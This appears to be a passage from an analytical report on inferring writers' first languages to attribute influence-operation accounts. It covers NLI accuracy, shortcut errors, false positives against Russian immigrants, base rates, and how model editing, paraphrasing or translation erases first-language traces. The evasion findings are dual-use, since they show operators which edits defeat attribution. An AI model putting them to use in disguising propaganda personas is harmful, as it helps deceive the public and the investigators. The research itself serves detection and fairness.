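Social media posts are much shorter than essays, and their writers may be far more fluent than students taking an English test. The best-known collection of such writing is from *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice* (Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner, 2018) and contains more than 250 million sentences from Reddit. The researchers inferred each writer's first language from the country label that users of some forums display beside their names. This method is reasonable for most people but wrong for many immigrants. A native Russian speaker with an American label counts as a native English speaker, so the collection mislabels some of the people whom a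 first-language test is most likely to accuse wrongly.

Nicholls and Alperin (2025), in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, trained a small Llama model on TOEFL11 and tested it on these Reddit authors. It identified the right group among six 78.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. For Indian authors, either Hindi or Telugu counted as correct. A version trained on Reddit data reached 92.0% accuracy on five languages.

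These results do not show that software can identify a writer's first language from a single comment. Nicholls and Alperin joined many comments by the same author into documents of about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 900 words, or 30 comments of 30 words each. Accuracy rose with length up to about that point. Uluslu and colleagues also found large gains between 50 and 150 words in their probability experiments, and GPT-4 often refused to answer when Zhang and Salle gave it fewer than 100 characters.

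The easier task of separating native from non-native writers shows the same effect. A model that Nicholls and Alperin trained on Reddit was right 98.7% of the time with 1,200 tokens, but 87.6% with 150. It scored 75% on 150-token extracts from essays by learners and native speakers, where random guessing would score 50%.

An investigator can therefore learn more from a persona with a long history than from a new account. Combining the persona's posts assumes that one person wrote them all, which may be false if an organisation's staff work in shifts. Secondary Infektion's single-use accounts left no series of posts to combine, though an article can be long enough to test on its own.

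### Guessing from names and stereotypes

A system can correctly identify a writer's first language without analysing their English. If an essay mentions growing up in Naples, Italian is a good guess even when the grammar is perfect. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a clue that goes with the right answer in the test data but may not elsewhere.

Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, measured how much a model depends on content. They replaced most of the content words in TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers with word-class labels. "Make products seem much better!" became "make [noun] seem much [adjective]!" Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.5% on the full essays to 55.2% on the masked essays. A traditional classifier using word-class sequences scored 76.2%.

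Shortcuts cannot explain the whole drop, because the masking also removed real linguistic evidence. An Italian speaker may write "sensible" for "sensitive" because of the Italian *sensibile*, and replacing the adjective hides the mistake. Grammar alone still contains plenty of information, since a smaller Llama model trained on masked essays reached 89.2%, higher than the larger model had managed without such training.

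*Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, September 2025) tested what happens when the content points to the wrong language. The researchers added a false hint to the end of essays in the same four languages. Some hints were signatures, such as a Spanish name with the address of a language school in Madrid. Others were stereotypes, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar and avoiding cappuccino in the afternoon. The researchers instructed the models to disregard names, places and cultural references.

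The models followed the hints anyway. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5 out of 100 on the original essays and 24.6, about the same as random guessing, on essays with a misleading signature. The explanations did not mention the signature and often cited language rules that do not exist, so an analyst who checked the answer by reading the explanation could easily have missed the problem.

One remedy is named entity masking, in which software replaces the names of people, places and organisations with a neutral marker. This raised the score with a false signature back to 95.6. Masking did not help with the stereotypes, because a remark about cappuccino, for example, contains no name to remove. The score there was 31.0 without masking and 28.3 with it. Masking can also remove useful evidence, such as a place name misspelled in a way typical of the writer's first language.

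The team's remedy was to have separate model instances list oddities of grammar, vocabulary and idiom, and a final instance choose the language from their notes without seeing the essay. This version scored only 73.7 on the original essays but stayed at about 73 with either kind of false hint. An investigator might well accept the lower score, because a system that relies on names and places will do worst on the accounts the investigator most wants to catch. An operator posing as a man from Ohio, for example, will give misleading hints by using an American name and mentioning American places.

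### A test on influence accounts

*Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* (2019) applied entity masking to a real operation. In 2018 Reddit published the names of 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the Internet Research Agency. The researchers trained a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, to distinguish sentences written by these accounts from sentences in randomly chosen Reddit comments. They trained one version on the original sentences and another with the named entities masked.

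The classifier's task was to detect sentences like the agency's, not to identify Russian speakers. To test whether it would confuse the two, the researchers also ran it on comments by Reddit users who said they were from Russia and on comments by users from English-speaking countries. They assumed that none of these users worked for an influence operation, so they counted every flag as an error.

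Two rates describe such a test. The true-positive rate is the share of operation material that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent material that it flags. On the agency's sentences, the true-positive rate was 75.1% without masking and 74.1% with it. The false-positive rates were high:

| Innocent sentences | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| By Russian users | 63.8% | 43.7% |
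| By users from English-speaking countries | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| By Russian users, with a name common in the agency's posts | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| By users from English-speaking countries, with such a name | 54.5% | 52.0% |

Without masking, the classifier flagged nearly two-thirds of the sentences by genuine Russian users. The rate was highest when they mentioned names such as Trump, Hillary or Bitcoin, which appeared often in the agency's posts. A Russian immigrant discussing an American election would have been among the people most at risk. (Some detectors of AI-written text also make more mistakes on non-native writers.)

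Masking lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 74.1% to 72.7%, but cut the gap between Russian users and native speakers from 25 percentage points to under 8. Most of the extra suspicion of Russian users therefore came from the names in their sentences, not their English. The remaining gap may reflect grammar and phrasing, or topics that masking did not hide.

The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 27% on random comments, less than half the rate for Russian users. A platform that tested its system only on random comments would have badly underestimated the harm to this minority.

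### The dispute over grammar-based accusations

People had already argued over the same risk when human analysts did the work. In March 2018 Ben Nimmo, then at DFRLab, published a guide to recognising Russian trolls that listed Russian-style grammar among the clues. The Russian state outlet RT attacked it in *Grammar mistakes mean you're a paid Kremlin troll, says Atlantic Council fellow*, which told Russian immigrants not to bother tweeting their opinions unless their English was flawless.

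RT had a stake in this, because Nimmo's guide treated repeated sharing of RT articles as a warning sign. But the article also quoted Yasha Levine, a Russian-born investigative journalist, who called Nimmo's advice "anti-immigrant crap". Levine wrote that most of the Russian immigrants he knew occasionally made such mistakes, and asked whether he and his family should be smeared as propaganda bots too.

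In his guide for DFRLab, Nimmo had himself conceded that linguistic clues are "generally insufficient to expose the troll". He noted that Polish and Latvian speakers also struggle with "the", and that careless accusations of trolling did more harm than good. Even RT acknowledged in its article that he did not consider imperfect English enough on its own, but it claimed that he would treat it as proof when combined with anti-Western opinions.

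His actual standard was stricter. An account had to share the Kremlin's line on most or all of a list of events, make the characteristic errors and pose as an American or British user. Even then, Nimmo wrote only that it "may be" a Russian-operated troll. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, pointed out in *RT Distorts Disinformation Detective's Guide to Russian Trolls* that none of his examples claimed to be a Russian immigrant. Most had Western-sounding names and typically claimed to be native-born.

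RT therefore misrepresented Nimmo, but Levine's worry was reasonable. Russian-style errors contradict only a claim to have grown up speaking English, which many accounts never make. Errors and opinions may also occur together for innocent reasons. Someone who grew up in Russia is probably more likely than the average American both to leave out "a" and "the" and to follow Russian news, so an analyst who counts these as two independent pieces of evidence will be too confident. An automated version of this problem appeared in the 2019 experiment, where the most false positives were among Russian users who mentioned names common in the agency's posts.

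### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a test far better than the 2019 classifier would fail if a platform ran it on every account, because operation accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to an operation, and the test has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Operation accounts | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
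| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are right. If a moderator spent half an hour on each flagged account, checking them all would take more than 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

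The test still provides useful information, as a calculation with odds shows:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The second term here is a likelihood ratio, like the one that compares two candidate languages, and it equals 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Before the test, the odds that a given account belonged to the operation were 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 111, so a flagged account is still almost certainly innocent.

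A false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic for a test based on language. Even a perfect detector of non-native English would flag every honest immigrant, tourist and foreign student. If they made up 10% of the innocent accounts, the false-positive rate would be 10%.

Feehan (2026), in *Framing Influence*, did a similar calculation with real data from the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts. The models used political vocabulary, moral language and emotion instead of grammar. When Feehan set the thresholds to catch 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts, fewer than 1% of flags were correct, whether Russian accounts made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the total.

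Rarity was only part of the reason. If 1% of accounts are Russian, picking accounts at random is right 1% of the time, so these scores did no better than chance. Feehan trained the models to tell American politicians, politically engaged users and random users apart, then used their scores to look for Russians. The result is good evidence that the agency's accounts resembled ordinary American ones in these respects, but it does not rule out that a test based on first-language traces might work better.

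### Using the test on a smaller pool

The same test becomes much more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose investigators notice 1,000 accounts that were created in batches and post the same links within seconds of each other. They include 80 of the operation's 100 accounts and 920 innocent ones. The test flags 72 of the 80 and about 9 of the 920, so roughly 89% of its flags are right, up from 0.9%.

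A flag from the test still multiplies the odds that an account belongs to the operation by 90, but those odds now start at about 1 to 11.5 instead of 1 to 9,999. The drawback is that investigators now miss 28 operation accounts, because 20 were never in the group and the test did not flag another 8. When the test was run on the whole platform, it missed only 10, but investigators would have had to check thousands of innocent people to find the other 90.

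The improvement depends on the false-positive rate staying at 1% inside the smaller group. It probably will if investigators chose the accounts by creation date, which has little to do with grammar. But the rate could rise if they chose accounts for repeating Russian talking points, because the innocent accounts in that group are more likely to belong to Russian speakers. Suppose all 920 innocent accounts did, and the masked classifier from 2019 flagged accounts at the same rates as it flagged sentences. It would flag about 59 operation accounts and 402 innocent ones. Only 13% of its flags would be right, compared with 8% if investigators picked accounts from the group at random.

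Software can combine language with other evidence. In *Still Out There*, Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the behaviour and language of the agency's Twitter accounts and tested it against 170,000 control accounts. About 78.5% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the agency, a far higher share of correct flags than in Feehan's tests. That figure also depends on how common the agency's accounts were in the data. If they had been ten times rarer and the error rates had stayed the same, only about 27% of the flags would have been correct.

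A smaller pool of suspects may also leave out the real writer. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) studied authorship attribution, which matches an anonymous text to one of several known writers and can link accounts run by the same person. They used Reddit comments by 411 people, 250 of them non-native English speakers. When the true author was among the suspects, attribution was equally likely to be wrong for native and non-native speakers' texts.

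Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author and made the software choose from the remaining suspects. It tended to pick someone who shared the author's status as a native or non-native speaker. For texts by non-native authors, this tendency was stronger when all the non-native suspects had the same first language. If a Russian-speaking operator is missing from a list of suspects, an innocent Russian speaker on the list is therefore more likely to be blamed. Investigators can reduce this risk by letting the software answer "none of these" and checking how often it does so when the real author is absent.

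## What model editing does to first-language traces

The amount of a writer's first language that remains in a post depends on how heavily a model edits it. A minimal edit only corrects errors. A fluency edit also smooths phrasing that is grammatical but awkward, and a paraphrase restates the whole text. In the invented post by the Ohio bus driver, a minimal edit would add the missing "the" before "government" but could leave the Russian idiom about noodles, because it breaks no rule of English grammar.

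### The editing experiment

The most direct test comes from Uluslu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (May 2026). They took 450 essays from a website for learners of English, 50 each by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. Every essay had at least 100 words, with an average of 193, and the researchers left out complete beginners. They compared five versions of each essay:

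- the original;
- a human minimal edit, which experts had already made for the collection;
- an automatic minimal edit, by a system that other researchers had designed to change as little as possible;
- an unrestricted correction, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini corrected the English with no limit on how much it changed;
- a paraphrase, for which GPT-4o mini rewrote the text to sound natural while keeping its meaning and tone.

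The unrestricted correction amounts to a fluency edit, because models without a limit tend to change phrasing that was already grammatical.

Software first masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words in each version. The larger GPT-4o then guessed the writer's first language, choosing from the nine languages and "Other". The researchers presented the options in three different orders and averaged the results, because models can favour an option for its position. They repeated the test with Qwen3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

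| Version | Word changes per 100 words, compared with the human minimal edit | GPT-4o accuracy | Qwen3.6-Plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Human minimal edit | 0 | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Automatic minimal edit | 9.7 | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Unrestricted correction | 26.3 | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase | 54.2 | 28.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-4o correctly identified the first language of 400 essays in their original form, 379 after automatic minimal edits and 129 after paraphrasing. The counts for human and automatic minimal edits differed by only four, so it made little difference whether the errors were corrected by hand or automatically.

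Correcting the errors therefore did surprisingly little to hide the writer's first language from GPT-4o. The model may still have used the errors in the originals and relied on other clues when they were gone. Qwen3.6-Plus lost about ten percentage points after minimal edits, which suggests that it depended more on errors.

### One sentence at each stage

A Hindi speaker's sentence about looking for ways to learn English shows which traces disappear at each stage. Its human and automatic minimal edits were identical.

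| Original | Minimal edit | Unrestricted correction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "searches the way" | "searches for the way" | "searches for ways" | "seeks ways" |
| "how to learn english" | "to learn English" | "to learn English" | "to improve their skills" |
| "most of learners searches" | "most learners search" | "most learners look" | "most turn" |
| "online method" | "an online method" | "online methods" | "online methods" |

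The minimal edit corrected the grammatical errors. It added the missing "for" and "an", removed the surplus "how" and "of", and made the verb agree with its subject. It kept "searches for the way to learn English", which is grammatical but sounds foreign. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that the phrase may come from a Hindi construction that pairs two clauses, roughly "which way one learns English, that way everyone searches for". The unrestricted correction removed this trace by changing "the way" to "ways".

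After that correction, GPT-4o still gave Hindi as the writer's first language, so other clues must have remained. The writer repeatedly began sentences with "As we know", which the researchers connect with Indian English and with formulas taught in some South Asian schools. The essay also called English crucial "to live well in this world", perhaps a literal translation of a Hindi expression. Neither phrase is an error, and the unrestricted correction left both in place. The paraphrase used "As we know" less often and replaced the other phrase with "navigating the world effectively". GPT-4o then gave Chinese as the first language, with low confidence.

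The researchers chose these explanations after seeing the results, and one essay is not enough to tell which phrase changed the classifier's prediction. They would have to put the phrases back one at a time and rerun the classifier to find out.

The same essay shows that a minimal edit may not produce good English. In another sentence, the automatic system left the words "is known as across word", an error any fluent reader would notice. Some minimally edited posts would therefore still look suspicious to a human investigator, even without a classifier.

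### How much survives

Accuracy alone makes the surviving traces look stronger than they are, because a classifier that guesses at random is sometimes right. With nine equally common languages, guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1%. A simple index corrects for this:

share surviving = (accuracy after editing − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

A value of 100% means that the classifier does as well after editing as before, and 0% means that it does no better than chance. For GPT-4o and the automatic minimal edits, the calculation is (84.2 − 11.1) ÷ (88.9 − 11.1), or 94%.

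| Version | Share surviving, GPT-4o | Share surviving, Qwen3.6-Plus | Approximate likelihood ratio of GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 64 |
| Human minimal edit | 95% | 84% | 46 |
| Automatic minimal edit | 94% | 85% | 43 |
| Unrestricted correction | 69% | 51% | 15 |
| Paraphrase | 23% | 22% | 3 |

The index measures how much of a particular classifier's advantage over guessing remains after a model edits the text. It does not count traces, so 69% does not mean that 69 of every 100 foreign-sounding phrases are still in the text.

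The likelihood ratios in the last column show how much evidence an investigator would lose. Each is GPT-4o's accuracy divided by its error rate for any one wrong language, assuming errors are spread evenly across all eight. After unrestricted correction, GPT-4o keeps more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, but its answer multiplies the investigator's odds by only 15. After a paraphrase, it multiplies them by about 3, too little to support an attribution without much stronger evidence.

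### Why the figure for paraphrases is hard to interpret

When a text no longer shows traces of the writer's first language, a good classifier should label it "Other". GPT-4o did this more often after paraphrasing, but it also frequently chose "Spanish" for writers who did not speak it. Qwen3.6-Plus made a similar error with "Chinese". Uluslu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data linked generic learner English with the largest groups of learners.

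This habit can be mistaken for skill. Suppose a classifier with no information answers "Spanish" for 40% of essays and splits the rest equally among the other eight languages. It will be right about 40% of the Spanish speakers' essays and 7.5% of everyone else's. Its average accuracy across the nine languages is still 11.1%, but anyone who looked only at the Spanish speakers' essays would conclude that their first-language traces had survived.

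After paraphrasing, GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's first language for 48% of the Spanish essays, 46% of the Hindi essays and 40% of the Chinese essays. These three languages accounted for 67 of its 129 correct answers. Much of the Spanish result may be due to GPT-4o's tendency to answer Spanish by default. The Hindi result is better evidence that traces survived, because Hindi was not its default answer, but with only 50 essays per language, it is imprecise.

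The default answers did not inflate overall accuracy in this experiment because every language had the same number of essays. Real investigations have no such balance. If all the writers in an operation spoke Chinese, Qwen3.6-Plus could seem very good at recognising their paraphrased posts because it often answers "Chinese". This default would also produce false leads to China when the writers spoke another language.

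Two more features of the test may make the index too low. "Other" was always a wrong answer, since every writer spoke one of the nine languages. A classifier that answered "Other" a third of the time and otherwise guessed at random among the nine would be right 7.4% of the time, so a baseline of 11.1% would be too high. Accuracy also ignores near misses. If GPT-4o judged a Japanese speaker's essay 35% likely to be by a Spanish speaker and 30% likely to be by a Japanese speaker, its answer would simply count as wrong.

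A better classifier might find more first-language traces in the same paraphrases, since the 23% measures only what GPT-4o could recover. The probability method that Uluslu and colleagues tested later reached 92.0% accuracy on the original versions of these essays. With a small Llama model, it was about twice as accurate as asking that model to name the language. They did not test it on the edited versions.

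A classifier's reported confidence can also mislead investigators. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 92.4% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases, but its accuracy on the paraphrases was only 28.7%, about half what its confidence implied.

### Research papers before and after language models

A laboratory experiment applies the same edit to every text, but real writers use many tools in different ways. Researchers at Nagoya University therefore collected 1,200 abstracts of published papers from an archive of language technology research. They took 50 abstracts from each of three periods for each of eight groups: native speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

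Nobody had recorded these authors' first languages, so the researchers estimated them. They used a language model to predict likely countries of origin from each name, and kept authors whose institution was in one of the top two countries. The first, second and last authors of a paper also had to share a country. The researchers then trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 other abstracts and tested them on each period. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

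| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

In *Can We Still Hear the Accent?* (March 2026), Utami and Sasano first attributed the decline to AI tools that turn distinctive phrasing into standard American English. They added significance tests in a fuller version in April, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, and reached a more cautious conclusion. The drop after 2015 was statistically significant for both classifiers, but the further drop after 2022 was significant for neither. The larger change began around the time Google introduced neural machine translation in 2016, years before ChatGPT.

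This matters for uplift because it suggests that older software was already removing first-language traces from some writing. However, translation software may not have caused the early decline, since research topics and the population of authors also changed. The study also does not rule out an effect from language models, because with 400 abstracts in each period, the test could easily have missed a real drop of several percentage points.

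The decline also differed greatly between languages. Qwen3-14B recognised 36 of the 50 Japanese abstracts from before 2016 but only 15 from 2023 onwards. For Chinese, the count barely changed, from 46 to 43. The researchers suggest that Chinese authors may use domestic models that edit English differently, but have no data on which tools were used. For Korean, the count rose from 38 to 49, but the classifier labelled about 106 abstracts from the last period as Korean, so most of those labels were wrong. Like "Spanish" in the essay experiment, "Korean" seems to have become a default answer.

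British English also became harder to recognise, with 28 correct answers before 2016 and 14 from 2023 onwards. Its speakers had no second-language errors to correct, so part of the overall decline probably reflects a general shift towards one style of academic English. Counts of "a", "an" and "the" also suggest this. Before 2016, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors used fewer articles than Europeans. The gap later narrowed, largely because French, German and Italian authors began to use fewer. A low number of articles has therefore become a weaker clue to an author's first language, at least in this kind of writing.

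To separate the effect of language models from these other changes, the researchers had GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 rewrite the abstracts. They used three strengths of editing, from proofreading to fuller rewriting, and never let a model classify text it had rewritten. By the index, the classifiers kept between 42% and 76% of their advantage over guessing on the abstracts from before 2016, depending on which models did the rewriting and the classifying. This is broadly consistent with the essay experiment, where unrestricted correction left 51% to 69%. But the published scores average the three strengths, so they cannot show whether proofreading alone removed less of the advantage.

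Rewriting reduced accuracy more than the passage of time had. The researchers treat this as an upper bound on the present effect because many authors do not use models or accept only some of their changes. An influence operation could come closer to the experiment's conditions by running every post through the same model.

After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, Qwen3-14B identified just over half of those by Chinese authors, down from 92% before the rewrite. About 92% of its "Chinese" labels were correct, up from 84%. In this collection, an investigator would have missed many more Chinese authors but would not have falsely identified more people as Chinese.

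In a much larger study, *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.65 million scientific papers published from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author based in a country where English is not the main language. They identified probable AI assistance from words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then measured how closely each paper resembled American papers from the same field and year. Compared with other papers, the AI-assisted ones moved closer to the American papers by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to 2022.

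The effect was small, but it was larger for teams from countries whose languages are more distant from English, as one would expect if models were removing first-language traces. But the similarity measure also responds to subject matter, and the study did not test whether anyone could still identify the writers' first languages. The study identified AI assistance by words that models use unusually often, so it probably missed the lightest edits, which add few of them.

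### Newer models, shorter posts and translation

The May 2026 experiment is a limited guide to influence operations. It used learners' essays rather than propaganda, and professional operators may begin with better English. The writers' nine first languages did not include Russian or Persian, and all the essays were in English. Each essay went through the editor only once, whereas a real user can reject changes or ask for more. The editing model, GPT-4o mini, was small and about two years old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with short social media posts, another target language or a leading 2026 model as the editor.

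The closest evidence on newer models concerns personal style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three commercial models improve 300 personal stories, some of them from Reddit, and then tried to match each new version to its original using measures of style. The matches were correct 14.3% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% for guessing. All three models therefore removed most of the personal style that these measures could detect, although GPT-5.4 left noticeably more than the others. The test did not involve the writers' first languages, so it supports the finding on paraphrases only indirectly.

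Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, also studied individual style and found the same difference between correcting and rewriting. Their software correctly identified a post's author from among 50 bloggers 81.5% of the time. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points after a conventional grammar corrector edited the posts and by 66.5 points after a small language model rewrote them heavily. On the same index, with chance at 2%, about 81% of the signal remained after correction and 16% after rewriting.

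The choice of classifier again made a large difference. A simpler classifier that counted short sequences of letters and words was almost as accurate on the original posts, but kept about 51% of its advantage after the heavy rewriting. A single survival figure therefore depends as much on the classifier as on the editor.

Malik and Awan's results also suggest that combining more of a persona's posts cannot restore everything that a model has removed. With 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%, however many the researchers combined. Guessing would still have done far worse, at 5%. No comparable result exists for first languages.

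It is also uncertain which of the five versions ordinary chatbot use resembles. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to revise 86 student essays written before ChatGPT. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students revising the same essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The models were given an expert's comments on each essay, which may explain some of the changes, although the emotional tone shifted even more without the comments.

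An operator who asks a chatbot only to fix mistakes may therefore get something closer to a fluency edit, and hide more first-language traces than intended. But this depends on the model. In Malik and Awan's study, asking for just grammar and spelling corrections reduced the simpler program's accuracy by only five points.

An operator can also write in another language, such as Russian, and have a model translate the text into English. The result will have none of the usual learner's errors, but translation leaves its own traces, which linguists call translationese. *Dialects of Translationese* describes earlier findings that simple classifiers can reliably identify a translated text's original language.

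*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) adds that language models translate more fluently and less literally than earlier software, which may weaken this clue. However, *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that translations by language models still show translationese. The editing experiment began with essays in English, so its survival figures do not apply to operators who use translation instead.

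## Whether models also remove cultural missteps

The editing experiments measured how well software could still identify a writer's first language, but did not check whether the text suited the place where its author claimed to live. People who call a model's writing fluent often fail to distinguish between removing signs of the writer's own culture and adding what a member of the imitated community would know.

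Suppose that someone who grew up in India is posing as a parent in Ohio and drafts a post about the local high school:

> Kindly congratulate our 10th standard boys, who won Sunday's football match 2–1.

A model that corrects the English might return this:

> Congratulations to our tenth-grade boys, who won Sunday's football game 2–1!

Both sentences are invented. The edit replaces "kindly", "10th standard" and "match", which are ordinary usage in India but odd in an Ohio parent's post. The new version no longer sounds Indian, but a real Ohio parent would still find it strange. The writer was thinking of soccer, but in Ohio "football" means American football, which cannot end 2–1 and which high schools usually play on Friday nights.

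*MAPLE* (2026) tests models on this same difficulty, using questions whose right answer depends on a country the question does not name, such as which grades count as primary school or which football league is the top one. A model editing text has a further problem, because it is usually supposed to keep the writer's meaning, and a cultural mistake is part of that meaning.

### Deleting signs of the writer's own culture

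*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deletion. The study collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. Five open models rewrote each text under three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs. The first instruction asked for more professional and grammatical writing. The second asked for better clarity and grammar, and the third added a request to preserve the writer's cultural voice.

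The researchers drew up a list of 108 expressions typical of the three non-American varieties, and software counted them before and after each rewrite:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) ÷ markers in the original

An email that starts with three markers and keeps one has an erasure rate of 67%. The table shows the results for the instruction to sound more professional.

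| Kind of marker | Example | Markers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 708 of 990 (71.5%) |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 467 of 830 (56.3%) |
| Vocabulary | "prepone" (move to an earlier time) | 482 of 1,300 (37.1%) |
| All | | 1,657 of 3,120 (53.1%) |

Navneet and colleagues also report a much lower average of 10.26% across all three instructions. That average seems to include texts that had no markers to remove, since the 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers in total. The 53.1% figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to a marker when a model edits the text containing it.

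Asking for preservation cut the average erasure rate by 29% compared with asking for professional writing. If the share of markers deleted fell by the same proportion, the models would still have removed about 38% of them. Some of the markers that stayed also lost their function. For example, a model might keep the word "kindly" but use it in a sentence where it no longer conveys respect for a superior.

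These results come from small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the outputs. Because the list of markers is fixed, a text could also lose all of them and still sound Indian through habits that are not listed. Similarly, the Hindi speaker's essay in the May 2026 editing experiment remained recognisable after a fluency edit.

This kind of deletion helps an operator posing as an American but may hurt one posing as a Nigerian, because it removes the expressions that would make the persona convincing. A supposed market trader in Lagos who writes like an American office manager might seem odd, but this would be weak evidence against the account because real Nigerians use chatbots too.

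### Idioms and dialects

Reports that language models misunderstand common idioms are now mostly out of date, at least for widely used languages. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-3 understood 60% of a set of English idioms, while people understood 92%, and later models failed on a quarter to a third of Danish idioms.

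More recent models do much better. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the meaning of an idiom from four options, without context. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose correctly for 97.8% of idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. It scored 84.0% across 12 languages and dialects with far less text online, including Yoruba, Kazakh and Moroccan Arabic.

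Choosing an idiom's meaning is easier than using the idiom naturally. When the same researchers had GPT-5 write short dialogues around the idioms, native speakers had to rewrite nearly all of the dialogues in Yoruba, Emirati Arabic and Minangkabau, a language of Indonesia.

Models can handle regional varieties of even a major language less well. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 111 models on expressions from France and Quebec. One Quebec expression, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche", literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire" and is used to mean "brace yourself". On the Quebec expressions, 73 models did significantly worse than on the French ones, and only 10 did significantly better. Commercial models still averaged 83% on the Quebec set, though their training data may have included some of the online sources. The test also doesn't measure whether models use expressions in the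 right setting. A model can know that "lâcher son fou" means to let loose and have fun, yet use it in a business meeting rather than on a Friday night with friends.

Few studies have native speakers judge model-written dialect. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers rated GPT-4o mini's answers an average of 1.1 out of 3 for how dialectal they were and 1.4 for authenticity. A human-translated sentence scored 2.5 and 1.8. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and extra training can improve such results. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained a small Llama model to write in different varieties of English. Excluding ties, annotators judged its output more dialectal than the ordinary version's 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for British English. However, an exaggerated imitation could also win such a comparison.

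A single word can sometimes show where a writer is from. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) gives the example of a computer mouse, which people call "shubiao" in mainland China and "huashu" in Taiwan. Software could correctly convert every mainland character into its Taiwanese form and still leave the mainland word in place.

### Everyday local knowledge

To be believable, a persona must also reflect how local people live. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested knowledge of daily life with questions such as when people in a region have dinner or what schoolchildren usually eat as a snack. At least five local people supplied the accepted answers for each place. The table gives the percentage of questions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got right.

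| Place and language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

For France, Japan and Egypt, the model did better in the local language than in English. For the other three places it did worse, so an operator writing in Irish or Moroccan Arabic would get poorer local knowledge as well as poorer prose. Multiple-choice questions were much easier for all six places, but someone composing a post has no options to choose from.

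GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but newer models did not necessarily do better. With retrieved notes about each region, one team's GPT-5.2 system averaged 59.5% on the short answers, the same as GPT-4.1 without notes. Both scores are probably too low, because the scoring software accepted only answers that closely matched the wording on its list. When people checked one system's Persian answers, they scored it 18 percentage points higher than the software had. Locals also disagree on questions such as when to have dinner, so a resident would not score 100% either.

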